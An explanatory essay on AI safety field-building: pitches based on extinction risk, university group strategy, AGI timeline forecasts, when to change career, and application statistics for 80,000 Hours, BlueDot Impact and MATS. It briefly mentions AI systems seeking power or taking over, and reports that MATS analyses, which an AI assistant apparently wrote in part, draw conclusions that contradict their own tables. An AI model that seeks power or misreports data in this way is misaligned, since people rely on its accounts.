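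Scholars could also read an argument from financial markets. If investors expected extremely powerful AI within 30 years, interest rates should have risen, because investors would expect either much faster economic growth or everyone's death. Rates hadn't risen, so perhaps such AI wasn't coming that soon. MATS made this dissent about timelines optional, but the core readings included dissent about policy, in a piece on how regulation can backfire. When a reviewer suggested pointing out that many of the readings were "dumb and wrong", the reply was that scholars would hopefully notice this on their own.

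### A pitch without the far future

In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda argued that people were making introductory pitches for effective altruism too complicated ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Nanda, who now mentors researchers at MATS, had recently joined Anthropic. The pitches often included longtermism, roughly the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Nanda was not a longtermist and didn't think a newcomer needed to be one.

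Nanda thought it was enough for a pitch to claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so the risk matters even if we count only people alive today. He also argued that a pitch should make as few strange claims as possible, because each one is another chance to lose the listener.

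Nanda's case for the AI figure starts from the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence under severe constraints, such as a limited energy supply and the width of the birth canal, so people can plausibly do better. If they build something much smarter than themselves, they may end up like gorillas, which survive only because humans want them to. It is very hard to specify the right objective, and a highly capable system that can plan and understands its situation may have a reason to seek power. Nanda didn't think the argument was obviously right, but he found it plausible enough to justify 1%. His own estimate was 10–20%.

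The pitch includes a lot about catastrophe but very little to suggest that it is urgent. "Within my lifetime" is a loose timeline, so a 25-year-old could accept the argument while expecting AGI in 2070.

Several commenters thought Nanda had left out too much. He had allowed that somebody could reasonably consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem than AI. One commenter said this reversed his conclusion, because if longtermism is what makes AI the most important problem rather than one of several, a programme that recommends AI should teach longtermism. Nanda replied that people who disagree about priorities usually disagree about the facts, so the facts should come first. By the end of the exchange he was happy for courses to keep some longtermism, provided it came after the risks and people knew they could work on the risks without accepting it.

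Another commenter calculated the cost per life saved, assuming that $100 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If you count seven generations of eight billion people, this comes to about $1,780, against roughly $4,500 for a good malaria programme. If you count only people alive now, it is $12,500, and the malaria programme is cheaper. A reply put the total cost at under $10 billion, which would bring the $12,500 below $1,250 and make reducing extinction risk cheaper again. These costs were guesses, and the ranking depends on them at least as much as on the 1%. Nanda answered that money is hard to turn into useful research, so someone able to do the research shouldn't switch to earning and donating.

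The most damaging objection was about whether people can do anything useful. Nanda said that a 1% chance of extinction from a problem with fewer than 500 people working on it felt "totally sufficient" to him. A commenter replied that you also need a good plan for lowering the 1%, and that many people in the field think careless work makes things worse. So the risk estimate is a reason to pay attention to the problem, but not evidence that a particular newcomer can reduce it. The same commenter added that some people already working on important, neglected problems don't need to switch.

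Others distrusted the number itself. One said that when people say "even if there's a 1% chance" without evidence, it might as well be 0.001%. Nanda agreed that a bare 1% was a poor argument, but said he was confident the risk was at least that high. A commenter worried that the pitch might attract people who accept the danger but not the ethics, and who might trade some safety for power. The commenter thought this was a fairly compelling account of how DeepMind and OpenAI began.

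A later critic applied Nanda's argument to a pause in AI development. If a ten-year pause cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and AI-driven medicine would otherwise have saved everyone who died in those ten years, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause. That assumption about medicine is extremely optimistic, but Nanda conceded that his argument couldn't justify a long pause for a small reduction in risk. He thought it still supported safety research and monitoring, which have much smaller downsides.

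### Student groups and the deadline

Timelines come early in some student courses. Columbia University Effective Altruism opened a reading group with the "What, Why, and When of AGI". At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) puts "Trends & Timelines" straight after an introduction to machine learning, and threat models three units later. In the spring, MAIA had called the unit "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory", with the same description. Most of the course is technical, and its outline mentions no deadline. Lens Academy's *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling and Shaping AI Futures* describes a course that teaches forecasting as a skill, and promises that graduates will be the people others ask about AI over lunch.

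*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) is far more urgent, but it addresses organisers rather than newcomers. Its author argues that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" and sets that deadline at the point when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. By then, the author reasons, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete, and AI will do any alignment research. The deadline would exist even if AI turned out to be safe, because it depends on AI replacing human researchers.

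The dates came largely from Cotra and Kokotajlo. In late 2023, Cotra's median estimate for that kind of automation was 13 years away, and in January 2025 she wrote that progress on some longer tasks was almost twice as fast as she had expected. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2027, including 19% for 2025 alone. Ruling out 2025 and leaving the rest of his forecast unchanged lowers that 50% to 38%.

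The author therefore concludes that groups should focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful difference within two or three years. The author recommends that organisers visit professors, run selective programmes and hold small gatherings instead of large events. People already doing good research are advised not to give it up to organise, and technically skilled students who can't contribute to technical safety within three years are advised to consider governance. The author also tells groups to plan for succession, in case timelines are longer than expected, and to look after members' wellbeing.

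One commenter accepted the deadline but disagreed with the advice about whom to recruit. The commenter pointed out that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work, and thought undergraduates would often be the better choice over two years. The author found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve.

A University of Chicago organiser questioned the deadline in a comment under *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Giving very junior students their first research experience might save them a year, but they would still need three or more years to reach a good organisation, which is too slow if AGI arrives in 2027. But the organiser thought groups have much more influence if more than five years are left, so it made sense to plan for that case. They admitted giving short timelines a much lower probability than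 most organisers did, and suspected this was why they found the argument attractive.

### Other ways in

Some groups attract people with practical work. The Atlanta group that wrote the post just mentioned answered two US government requests for information on AI strategy. About a dozen members spent three weeks on the responses, and the group directly involved public policy students and faculty for the first time. The work appealed to people as public service, and nobody had to accept a timeline or a risk estimate first. The short-timelines strategy also recommends answering such requests, as a test of whether someone suits policy work.

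Other organisers have chosen to leave catastrophic risks until later. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, includes one who at first "didn't emphasize catastrophic risks too much" and presented the programme as an exploration of AI's effects on society. A physics professor came wanting to learn about reducing bias in her research and found that the subject was much bigger than she had expected. Organisers who use this gentle introduction should be open about what the later weeks cover, or people may feel that they signed up for something else.

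The stakes a course describes can also change with its audience. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, a five-week adaptation of BlueDot's curriculum, covers policy, city budgets and the safety of constituents. It still keeps some urgency by describing advanced AI as an immediate reality.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) offers the broadest alternative. It argues that campaigners should begin with what already worries people, such as jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, says these problems all stem from companies gathering enormous power without being accountable to anyone. Campaigners could then present extinction risk as an extension of those fears. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned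 about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement built this way would end up dropping extinction risk. He also thinks that popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and that a badly run campaign could damage experts' credibility. Transformer answers that a concern the public ranks at the bottom may need allies to be heard. That is a fair point about the present approach, but it doesn't show that people who march against a data centre will later press for controls on superintelligence.

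The two sides are mostly arguing about political support, which is a different problem from filling a course. A campaign needs a message that appeals to a large part of the public, while BlueDot's five-day course had 20 places. Someone who joins a campaign over their children's use of chatbots may not want to become an alignment researcher, and the campaign doesn't need them to. Leicht does accept that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

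## Does a short timeline mean that a person should change career now?

In April 2025, Todd published "Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?" Answering yes depends on four claims: that AGI may come soon, that work done before it comes matters more than work done later, that the reader can learn enough and find a role in time to help, and that the losses from waiting would outweigh the gains.

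Most of the public argument is about when advanced AI will arrive, but half of these claims are about the reader's own circumstances. A 19-year-old student and a 45-year-old civil servant could agree on every date and still be right to make different career choices.

### The spread of forecasts

80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Other forecasters give earlier or much later dates, often for different events.

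Many of the nearest dates are for the automation of AI research and development (R&D), which could set off the feedback loop that 80,000 Hours warns about. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, Todd said that each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps ten million researchers, and he cited an estimate that five years of progress might happen in one. In February, he had been shocked that many of the people he thought had the best forecasting records gave this a 10% chance of happening in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives it a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the same date at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Informed people therefore differ by a factor of two on roughly the same event and deadline.

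Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, said in July that his timelines had shortened by about a year. He would be shocked to see fully automated AI R&D in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He also saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Outsiders also don't know how far training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, carries over to messy ones, such as running a shop. Even if a company replaced all its researchers with AI, progress might only double in speed, because there wouldn't be enough computing power for the experiments.

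Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, collected forecasts of broader thresholds in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, including his own and one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and an 80% interval leaves out a 10% chance at each end.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
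| Clark | AI R&D automated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | AI R&D fully automated | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
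| Erdil | All remote work automated | Median 2045 |

AI could automate its own research in 2028 but not transform the world until 2038, so an early forecast in the table and a late one could both be right.

Forethought quotes Kokotajlo as a leading figure in the short-timelines camp. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to reach his threshold, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have done so by then. He gives about a 10% chance that it happens within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. Ord points out that almost anyone who heard his median as "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

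Small disagreements about what AI can do today also move the predicted date a long way. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, explains a simple method for predicting when AI will fully automate coding, a narrower event than AGI. The method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers now and assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guess is that programmers work at 2 times their old speed, a gain of 1, and he treats 1.04 times, a gain of 0.04, as roughly the lowest possible figure. Going from 0.04 to 1 takes more than four and a half doublings, so two people who agree completely about the trend could still predict dates years apart.

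A newcomer who averages the forecasts still faces wide uncertainty. On Metaculus, a site where the public posts forecasts, the average time to AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over five years, and Forethought describes the site's current estimate as very broad. Ord thinks everyone should have a broad distribution because well-informed people disagree so much. He later told Wiblin that his median was 2038 but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

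The claim that AGI may come soon is therefore well supported, but the claim that it will is not. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an early date also gives a 70% chance to having more time.

### Does the work before AGI matter most?

The strategy for university groups described above more or less assumes that human work on technical safety will stop mattering once AGI arrives, which leaves only the years before it. Todd instead writes in the 80,000 Hours primer that AGI might arrive in three to five years, but that unusually good opportunities would probably continue for one to ten years afterwards. Adding these ranges gives the 4 to 15 years that he tells people to plan for.

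He includes the later years for two reasons. He thinks the most pivotal moments will probably come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures, so being well placed then matters more than being busy now. He also expects each person to have far more leverage later, because they could direct hundreds of digital workers. Ord is less hopeful about the period after transformative AI, and expects it to disrupt plans that haven't produced results by then. This disagreement matters about as much as several years' difference in a forecast, and there is very little evidence to settle it.

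A separate argument for acting as if AGI will come soon, even if it probably won't, is that each person's work might count for more if it does, because few people are working on the problem and the world is badly prepared. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor examined this argument in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They compared the leverage of work in worlds where AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. By leverage they mean how much good a given effort would do in a world, leaving aside how likely that world is.

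MacAskill and Taylor agreed that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But a later date gives people time to build up money, staff and understanding. They also argued that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well. They estimated that the 2035 future would be 30–50% more valuable than the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the figure is 50%, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should favour the 2027 world only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points in that one.

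These numbers are uncertain. One input was the chance that people with good enough values end up in charge, assuming the world has avoided several other disasters. For 2027, Taylor put it at 57% and MacAskill at 16%. They warned that the earliest scenario might have come out best if they had made the estimates on a different day.

Their advice depends on a person's role. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately should concentrate on short timelines. Funders should look more towards 2035, and people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should perhaps look further still. Somebody who has just watched a video about AI risk isn't in any of these groups yet. That person may join the first group, but only after a delay, and is trying to decide whether the delay is worth it.

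### Todd's three scenarios

When Qureshi interviewed Todd on the 80,000 Hours podcast, she mentioned a joke that the organisation should rename its book "8,000 Hours", or about four years of full-time work. Todd answered with three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years, as people at the leading AI companies expect, and more general AGI follows in perhaps 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, those people are broadly right but too optimistic about bottlenecks, and the automated researcher doesn't arrive until the early 2030s. In the slowest, the current approach stops producing gains and computing power becomes too expensive to keep scaling up, so progress could stall for several decades.

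Todd's case for betting on the fastest scenario is that it's the most dangerous and neglected, and that anyone who bets on it and is wrong probably won't have closed off many other options. His case against is that someone who has just started college might not have graduated by 2029. A person who has spent ten years working their way up in government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a student may do better to bet on having more time.

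He combined the two by saying that a person's ability to help curves upwards while the leverage of the work falls, and that the best year to aim for is where the curves cross. This isn't quite right mathematically, because ability and leverage have different units, so the crossing point depends on how somebody draws the graph. The aim should be to maximise ability multiplied by leverage, which means it pays to keep training for as long as ability is growing by a larger factor than leverage is shrinking. If another year of training makes someone 30% more useful, it's worth taking as long as leverage falls by less than about 23% that year. His practical conclusion, that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one, still holds.

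The 80,000 Hours primer gives rough advice by age. People under 24 should usually put more weight on building career capital, people over 30 should put more weight on using the skills they have, and people between 25 and 30 could go either way. Todd adds that the right choice depends a lot on a person's opportunities. He tells people with some experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Beginners can apply too, but most will probably need to spend one to three years building skills first. He also thinks it is better to spend two years excelling at something less relevant than four years being mediocre at something directly related to AI.

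An undergraduate who followed this advice would often stay at university.

Todd is more optimistic about people with transferable skills. He said on the podcast that it's very possible to get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months without a background in AI. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours often named management, hiring and accounting among the skills they lacked. In a summary of the interview, Qureshi (2026) suggested starting with some essential readings and a BlueDot course, then talking to people at the organisations, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show them. An accountant could certainly learn enough about AI in that time, but an employer might not hire them, and a shortage of accountants doesn't mean there are many vacancies.

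Todd's history mildly supports moving early. Around 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told people that it was a good time to work on AI, and he says that many who listened are now very senior in non-profits, safety teams and government. He stayed to build effective altruism and now almost wishes he had followed the advice. But those people moved when few expected AGI within a decade, and they took years to become influential, so their success shows the value of having ten years to build a career at least as much as the value of hurrying.

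### Which future to plan for

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, described people who discovered AI safety, adopted short timelines and high risk estimates, and immediately dropped everything for research that might produce results quickly. He thought many of them didn't have the skills or research experience to make much difference if timelines were as short as they feared.

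Kidd suggested that people write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each year, they would also write the plan they would follow if they were certain of that date, and how much that plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They would then multiply each reduction by the probability of its year and work towards the plan with the highest result. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. The squiggle in the title means "approximately", because Kidd thought people who dislike risk might want to blend the plans so that they do some good in every case.

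He warned people not to adjust their probabilities to justify the plan they already liked. He also asked what would happen if everybody followed the method. A commenter answered that if they all started PhDs, the field would produce less research in the meantime.

Others thought Kidd had made waiting look too attractive. One said that people tend to overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute. A few researchers had done useful work in their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. Some respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. The same person argued that a researcher seems more useful as one of 300 than as one of 1,500. Another commenter put most of the probability within five years and complained that Kidd's dates would mislead people into not helping at all.

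Kidd's rule also omits the value a plan would have if AGI arrived earlier or later than the plan assumes. A plan for 2027 would still do some good if AGI came in 2042, and a PhD begun with 2042 in mind may be useful if it came in 2032. One commenter suggested comparing whole strategies over several periods, including what a person would do if 2027 passed without AGI, which is a better comparison but takes more work.

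Another reader used a mathematical rule for deciding when to stop searching, which suggests exploring for about 37% of the time available. With 15 years to go, that meant five or six years, but the answer depended almost entirely on when they started counting. If they counted their earlier job in software as exploration, they had about three years left to explore, and if they also counted their degree, they had less than one.

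An adviser at 80,000 Hours made a simpler calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Metaculus forecasters then gave a 9% chance that AI had already met their definition of AGI, and a 41% chance that it would take at least six more years. If work done after AGI is useless, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person slightly more than twice as effective. The adviser didn't trust the forecasts enough to rely on this result, and thought a person's fit with a particular PhD mattered much more than the timeline.

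A critic accepted the point about fit but not the title. The critic seems right that fewer people should be doing PhDs if timelines have shortened, even if the right choice for any one of them still depends mostly on the person. The adviser's calculation is also crude, because it treats someone who graduates one year before AGI as no worse off than someone who graduates twenty years before it.

### An illustrative sum

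Whether to enter the field now or train first depends partly on how many useful years a person has left. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a person has 3 useful years left, a 40% chance of 8 and a 30% chance of 20. Someone who enters the field now produces 1 unit of useful work a year. Someone who trains first produces nothing for three years. After that, a student who had a lot to learn produces 3 units a year, and an experienced professional who already knew most of what they needed produces 1.2.

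| Useful years left | Chance | Enter now | Student trains first | Professional trains first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 40% | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 30% | 20 | 51 | 20.4 |
| Expected total | | 10.1 | 21.3 | 8.5 |

The student should train first and the professional should start work now, even though they have the same timeline. Three years of training is worth it here if it raises yearly output by more than about 42%.

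Only a large change in the forecast would reverse the student's answer. For entering now to be the better choice, the chance of having only three years would have to rise from 30% to more than 85%, with the other two scenarios staying in the same proportion to each other. If the forecast stayed the same, work in the short scenario would have to matter over 13 times as much as work in the others, which is a far bigger advantage than any in MacAskill and Taylor's estimates of how the value of the future varies.

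Todd's point about falling leverage matters more. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, training first is only slightly better than entering now, by 4.3 to 3.9. At 25%, entering now is better, by 3.3 to 3.1. So a student who expects the field to fill up quickly, or governments to take over most of the work, has a better reason to hurry than one whose only reason is an alarming forecast.

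The same method can test the primer's claim that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably a good deal. Over Todd's minimum of four years, a person who spends the first year this way produces 3.9 years' worth of work at their original productivity, instead of 4. Over his maximum of 15 years, they produce 18.2 instead of 15. His advice is sound for nearly the whole range he asks people to consider.

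### Learning, rejection and mistakes

The sum treats training and work as separate, but they often overlap, so the choice that matters is where to learn, and some of the options pay a salary. If the student could get a job now and learn as much there as on a course, producing 1 unit a year at first and 3 a year after three years, the total would be 24.3 units and entering now would produce more after all. 80,000 Hours says in its primer that a relevant job is often the best way to gain career capital. However, the adviser who wrote about PhDs thinks a PhD is usually more like a junior research job than more years of school, and cites students whose research was already valuable.

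It also assumes that an employer will hire the person. Many won't, and a rejected applicant who has already resigned produces nothing while looking for something else. If an untrained person had only a 50% chance of ever getting in, the 10.1 would fall to about 5. Training may improve those odds as well as the quality of the person's work. But applying is much less risky than resigning, so a student can send some applications before deciding, as Todd recommends.

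Some work does more harm than good, and a beginner may find it harder than an expert to tell which. If a newcomer's work has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, they produce 0.4 units a year on average instead of 1. Training is worth more than the calculation suggests if it reduces that chance, and less if it only makes a misguided person more effective.

People can also change course later. A student can leave a PhD early if forecasts of AI timelines get shorter, and Todd thinks someone who spends five years on AI can probably go back to their previous path.

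Useful policy work may be spread very unevenly across the years. In 2026, one argument for planning policy careers around the next one to four years was that a few short periods will account for most of what anybody achieves. A government that has ignored a proposal for years may want it within a week, as happened with pandemic plans in March 2020. On this view, people can't predict these moments, so they should already be working close to government, with the right contacts and the freedom to drop other things, and a six-year PhD is a terrible bet. Many policy questions are also so new that a determined person can become a leading expert on a narrow one within about a year.

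This argument is good for someone who could be in place within a year, and it's one way that early work could be worth 13 times as much. It's less persuasive for someone who couldn't. The examples of rapid success include only people who succeeded, and nobody has counted how many others tried the same thing and failed. Some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had also spent years writing the plans that suddenly became useful.

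### Recruitment has a delay too

Recruiters face the same calculation with an added delay, because they have to find and persuade someone before that person can start training or looking for work. Forethought gives outreach to high-school and college students as an example of work that seems much less valuable if AI R&D is automated by 2027 than if it takes until 2035 or 2045. Ord lists major career changes and training promising students among the activities that take years to produce benefits. He writes that if only the next three years count, quicker options are better than most of the activities on that list.

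Todd has drawn this conclusion about his own career. He told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that shorter timelines strengthen the case for working directly on AI instead of building the effective altruism movement, because movement building is a less direct way to influence AI.

The date matters so much because growth compounds. Forethought says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, a community would be 21–56% larger after two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten. Ord's own experience is of work that builds slowly. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and Forethought reports that more than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later.

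Recruitment can still be worthwhile, even if it takes years to produce results. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so he would discount a project that needs five years to produce results by about 20%, and then discount it further because the field will be less neglected later. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time after considering them. He thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue such projects.

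But the delay does affect who an urgent message suits, a point made in the strategy for university groups. A recruiter who wants first-year undergraduates is mostly relying on AGI taking more than a few years to arrive, and should tell them that.

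## Who applies, and who is admitted?

80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and MATS all receive many more applications than they did a few years ago, and now appear to turn down most of them. They count different things, though, and the same person may well apply to all three.

### The growth in applications

80,000 Hours has published the longest run of yearly figures, for its free advising calls.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
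|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications rose more than tenfold in four years, while calls rose less than fivefold. 80,000 Hours says that staffing is the main limit on the service, and that raising its bar for accepting people cut the number of calls by about 20%. The last column is only roughly an acceptance rate, because someone who applies in December may have their call in January. Later figures will be harder to interpret, since advisers have started approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply.

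Not all of these people wanted to work on AI. All the growth in the table came before 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus in 2025, and the totals don't separate people worried about AI from those worried about other problems, such as malaria.

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 alignment course and offered places to 342 people (76%). It is much stricter now, rejecting more than half of applications to its flagship course, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*. It doesn't give the total number of applications, and its figures for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. *Announcing Incubator Week v2*, its notice about a week-long programme for people founding organisations, mentions "over 2,000 applications" immediately after naming the two courses that feed into the programme, so the number could refer to the courses or to the programme itself.

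In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) passed on a figure from Josh Landes that BlueDot's application rate was multiplying by 4.7 each year. In January 2026, Kidd gave the rate as 370% a year in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. This is the same figure rather than a second estimate, since growing by 370% means multiplying by 4.7. Kidd thought the growth was far too fast to last and attributed it to BlueDot's marketing.

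BlueDot Impact's participant counts are more complete. It reports 400 people on its first course in 2022, 900 trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These add up to 4,800, which fits the total of about 5,000 in its *Course portfolio vision*, from around 2025. By 2026 the total had passed 10,000, so BlueDot trained about as many people in the following year or so as in its first three years. Even as it added places this quickly, BlueDot went from accepting three-quarters of applicants to rejecting most of them, but the 2022 and current courses are different.

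People who are well into other careers are applying too. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first cohort. Its organisers liked the applications and expanded the workshop. Jacob writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that they still rejected most applicants, including some they had wanted to accept.

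### How far to trust the MATS figures

The most detailed figures for MATS come from a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, prepared to help plan selection for the autumn programme. MATS (2026) very probably produced them, although the website hosting them has no MATS branding or named author, and MATS doesn't seem to link to it. The analyses use anonymised records from five cohorts, cite an internal memo and describe faults in the application form, all of which an outsider would struggle to obtain. They also put the summer 2026 programme at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as MATS's *Summer 2026* does.

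The tables are more reliable than the commentary on them. Several written conclusions contradict the numbers beside them, and phrases such as "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI assistant wrote at least some of the text. The counts also differ between documents. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 people reached the final stage of selection in summer 2026, but MATS's summary, *10.0 process & design questions*, gives 1,064.

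MATS ran two cohorts a year, in summer and winter, until cohort 10.0 in summer 2026. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for the last five cohorts.

| Cohort | Season | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| 7.0 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| 9.0 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

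The summer programmes attracted more applicants than the winter ones that followed them, so it makes sense to compare summers with summers. Applications rose by 23% from one summer to the next, and by 52% the year after. In September 2025, Kidd put the growth at 70% a year, and later at 40–70%. The lower end of that range is closer to the table's figures.

Some of the latest rise in applications may only reflect a change in how MATS counts them. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who submitted its first form and about 7% of those who completed every stage. If the 1,454 completed applications are the ones that went through every stage, between 2,200 and 2,400 people must have submitted the first form. In summer 2026, MATS changed the process so that people could apply to particular mentors only after passing two rounds of screening, and its 2,210 "completed" applications include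 everyone who completed the first form. The number of people who started an application may therefore have hardly changed, even though the table shows completed applications rising by half.

MATS's acceptance rate has fallen too much since 2022 for a change of definition to explain. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications. It now tells applicants that it selects about 4–7%, a range that covers both ways of counting. It has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all of them in summer 2022 and 27% for the winter 2026 programme.

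A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the people who get in are better. If 1,000 more unsuitable people applied next year, the rate would fall sharply, but MATS could still choose the same fellows. A newcomer can use the rate as a rough guide to their chances, but how well it works depends on how closely they resemble the other applicants.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS fellows work in "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Before 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants, but for cohort 10.0 MATS did the early sorting centrally.

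| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited by a stream to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

(The total is 2,203 rather than 2,210 because seven people appeared twice.)

At the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly didn't meet a minimum standard. At the second stage, language models scored the remaining applications. For the empirical track, which is by far the largest, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS reduced the research score by up to 40% if the applicant's experience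 was far from the work they wanted to do. The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants.

The remaining 804 applicants chose the streams they wanted, and mentors reviewed them and ranked 189. All 189 got either an offer or a place on the 63-person waiting list.

Two-thirds of the people who didn't get an offer dropped out before a stream had reviewed them. This is understandable with 2,200 applications for about 120 places, but it gives the scoring criteria a great deal of influence over who enters the field, whether or not the scores predict a fellow's later work. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* warns applicants that they may be disqualified for using a language model on any part of the form that doesn't expressly permit it.

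The empirical track had the highest success rate, with 107 offers from 1,683 applicants (6.4%), followed by technical governance (5.4%), theory (5.2%), policy and strategy (3.8%) and computing infrastructure (2.2%). The commentary wrongly says that theory and infrastructure applicants got through most stages at higher rates. Infrastructure applicants did worse than empirical ones at every stage. But people could choose several tracks, and an offer counts under each track chosen, so someone who chose both theory and empirical work and joined an empirical stream also raises the theory figure.

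### Who is in the pool

Between MATS cohorts 6.0 and 9.0, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, and the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The commentary again describes the opposite trend, towards people with fewer formal qualifications.

The table doesn't establish whether the share of applicants with doctorates fell in cohort 10.0. It lists only 8% at doctoral level, but the shares for that cohort add up to 75%, compared with 98–101% for the others, and the missing 25 percentage points are more than the apparent fall.

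Kidd said on the podcast that the median fellow is 27, about 20% of fellows don't have a bachelor's degree and about 15% already have a PhD. The 28% of applicants at doctoral level may include people who are still studying for a doctorate, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that MATS prefers people without one. Roughly half of fellows are international, according to MATS, but there is no matching figure for applicants.

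MATS did not collect gender data for cohort 6.0. The figures for the next four cohorts come from MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. There, "passed" means meeting the mentors' standard or, for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, an approximation of it.

| Cohort | Women, as a share of those who gave a gender | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
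| 8.0 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9.0 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 10.0 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and a lower rate in two, and the differences are small enough to be chance. Across all four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. The rise in women's share of applicants looks steadier, but only 54–62% of applicants in each cohort gave a gender. If women have become more willing to answer, their recorded share would rise even if no more of them applied. The figures on race are even less reliable, because many groups are small and many answers are missing from 9.0.

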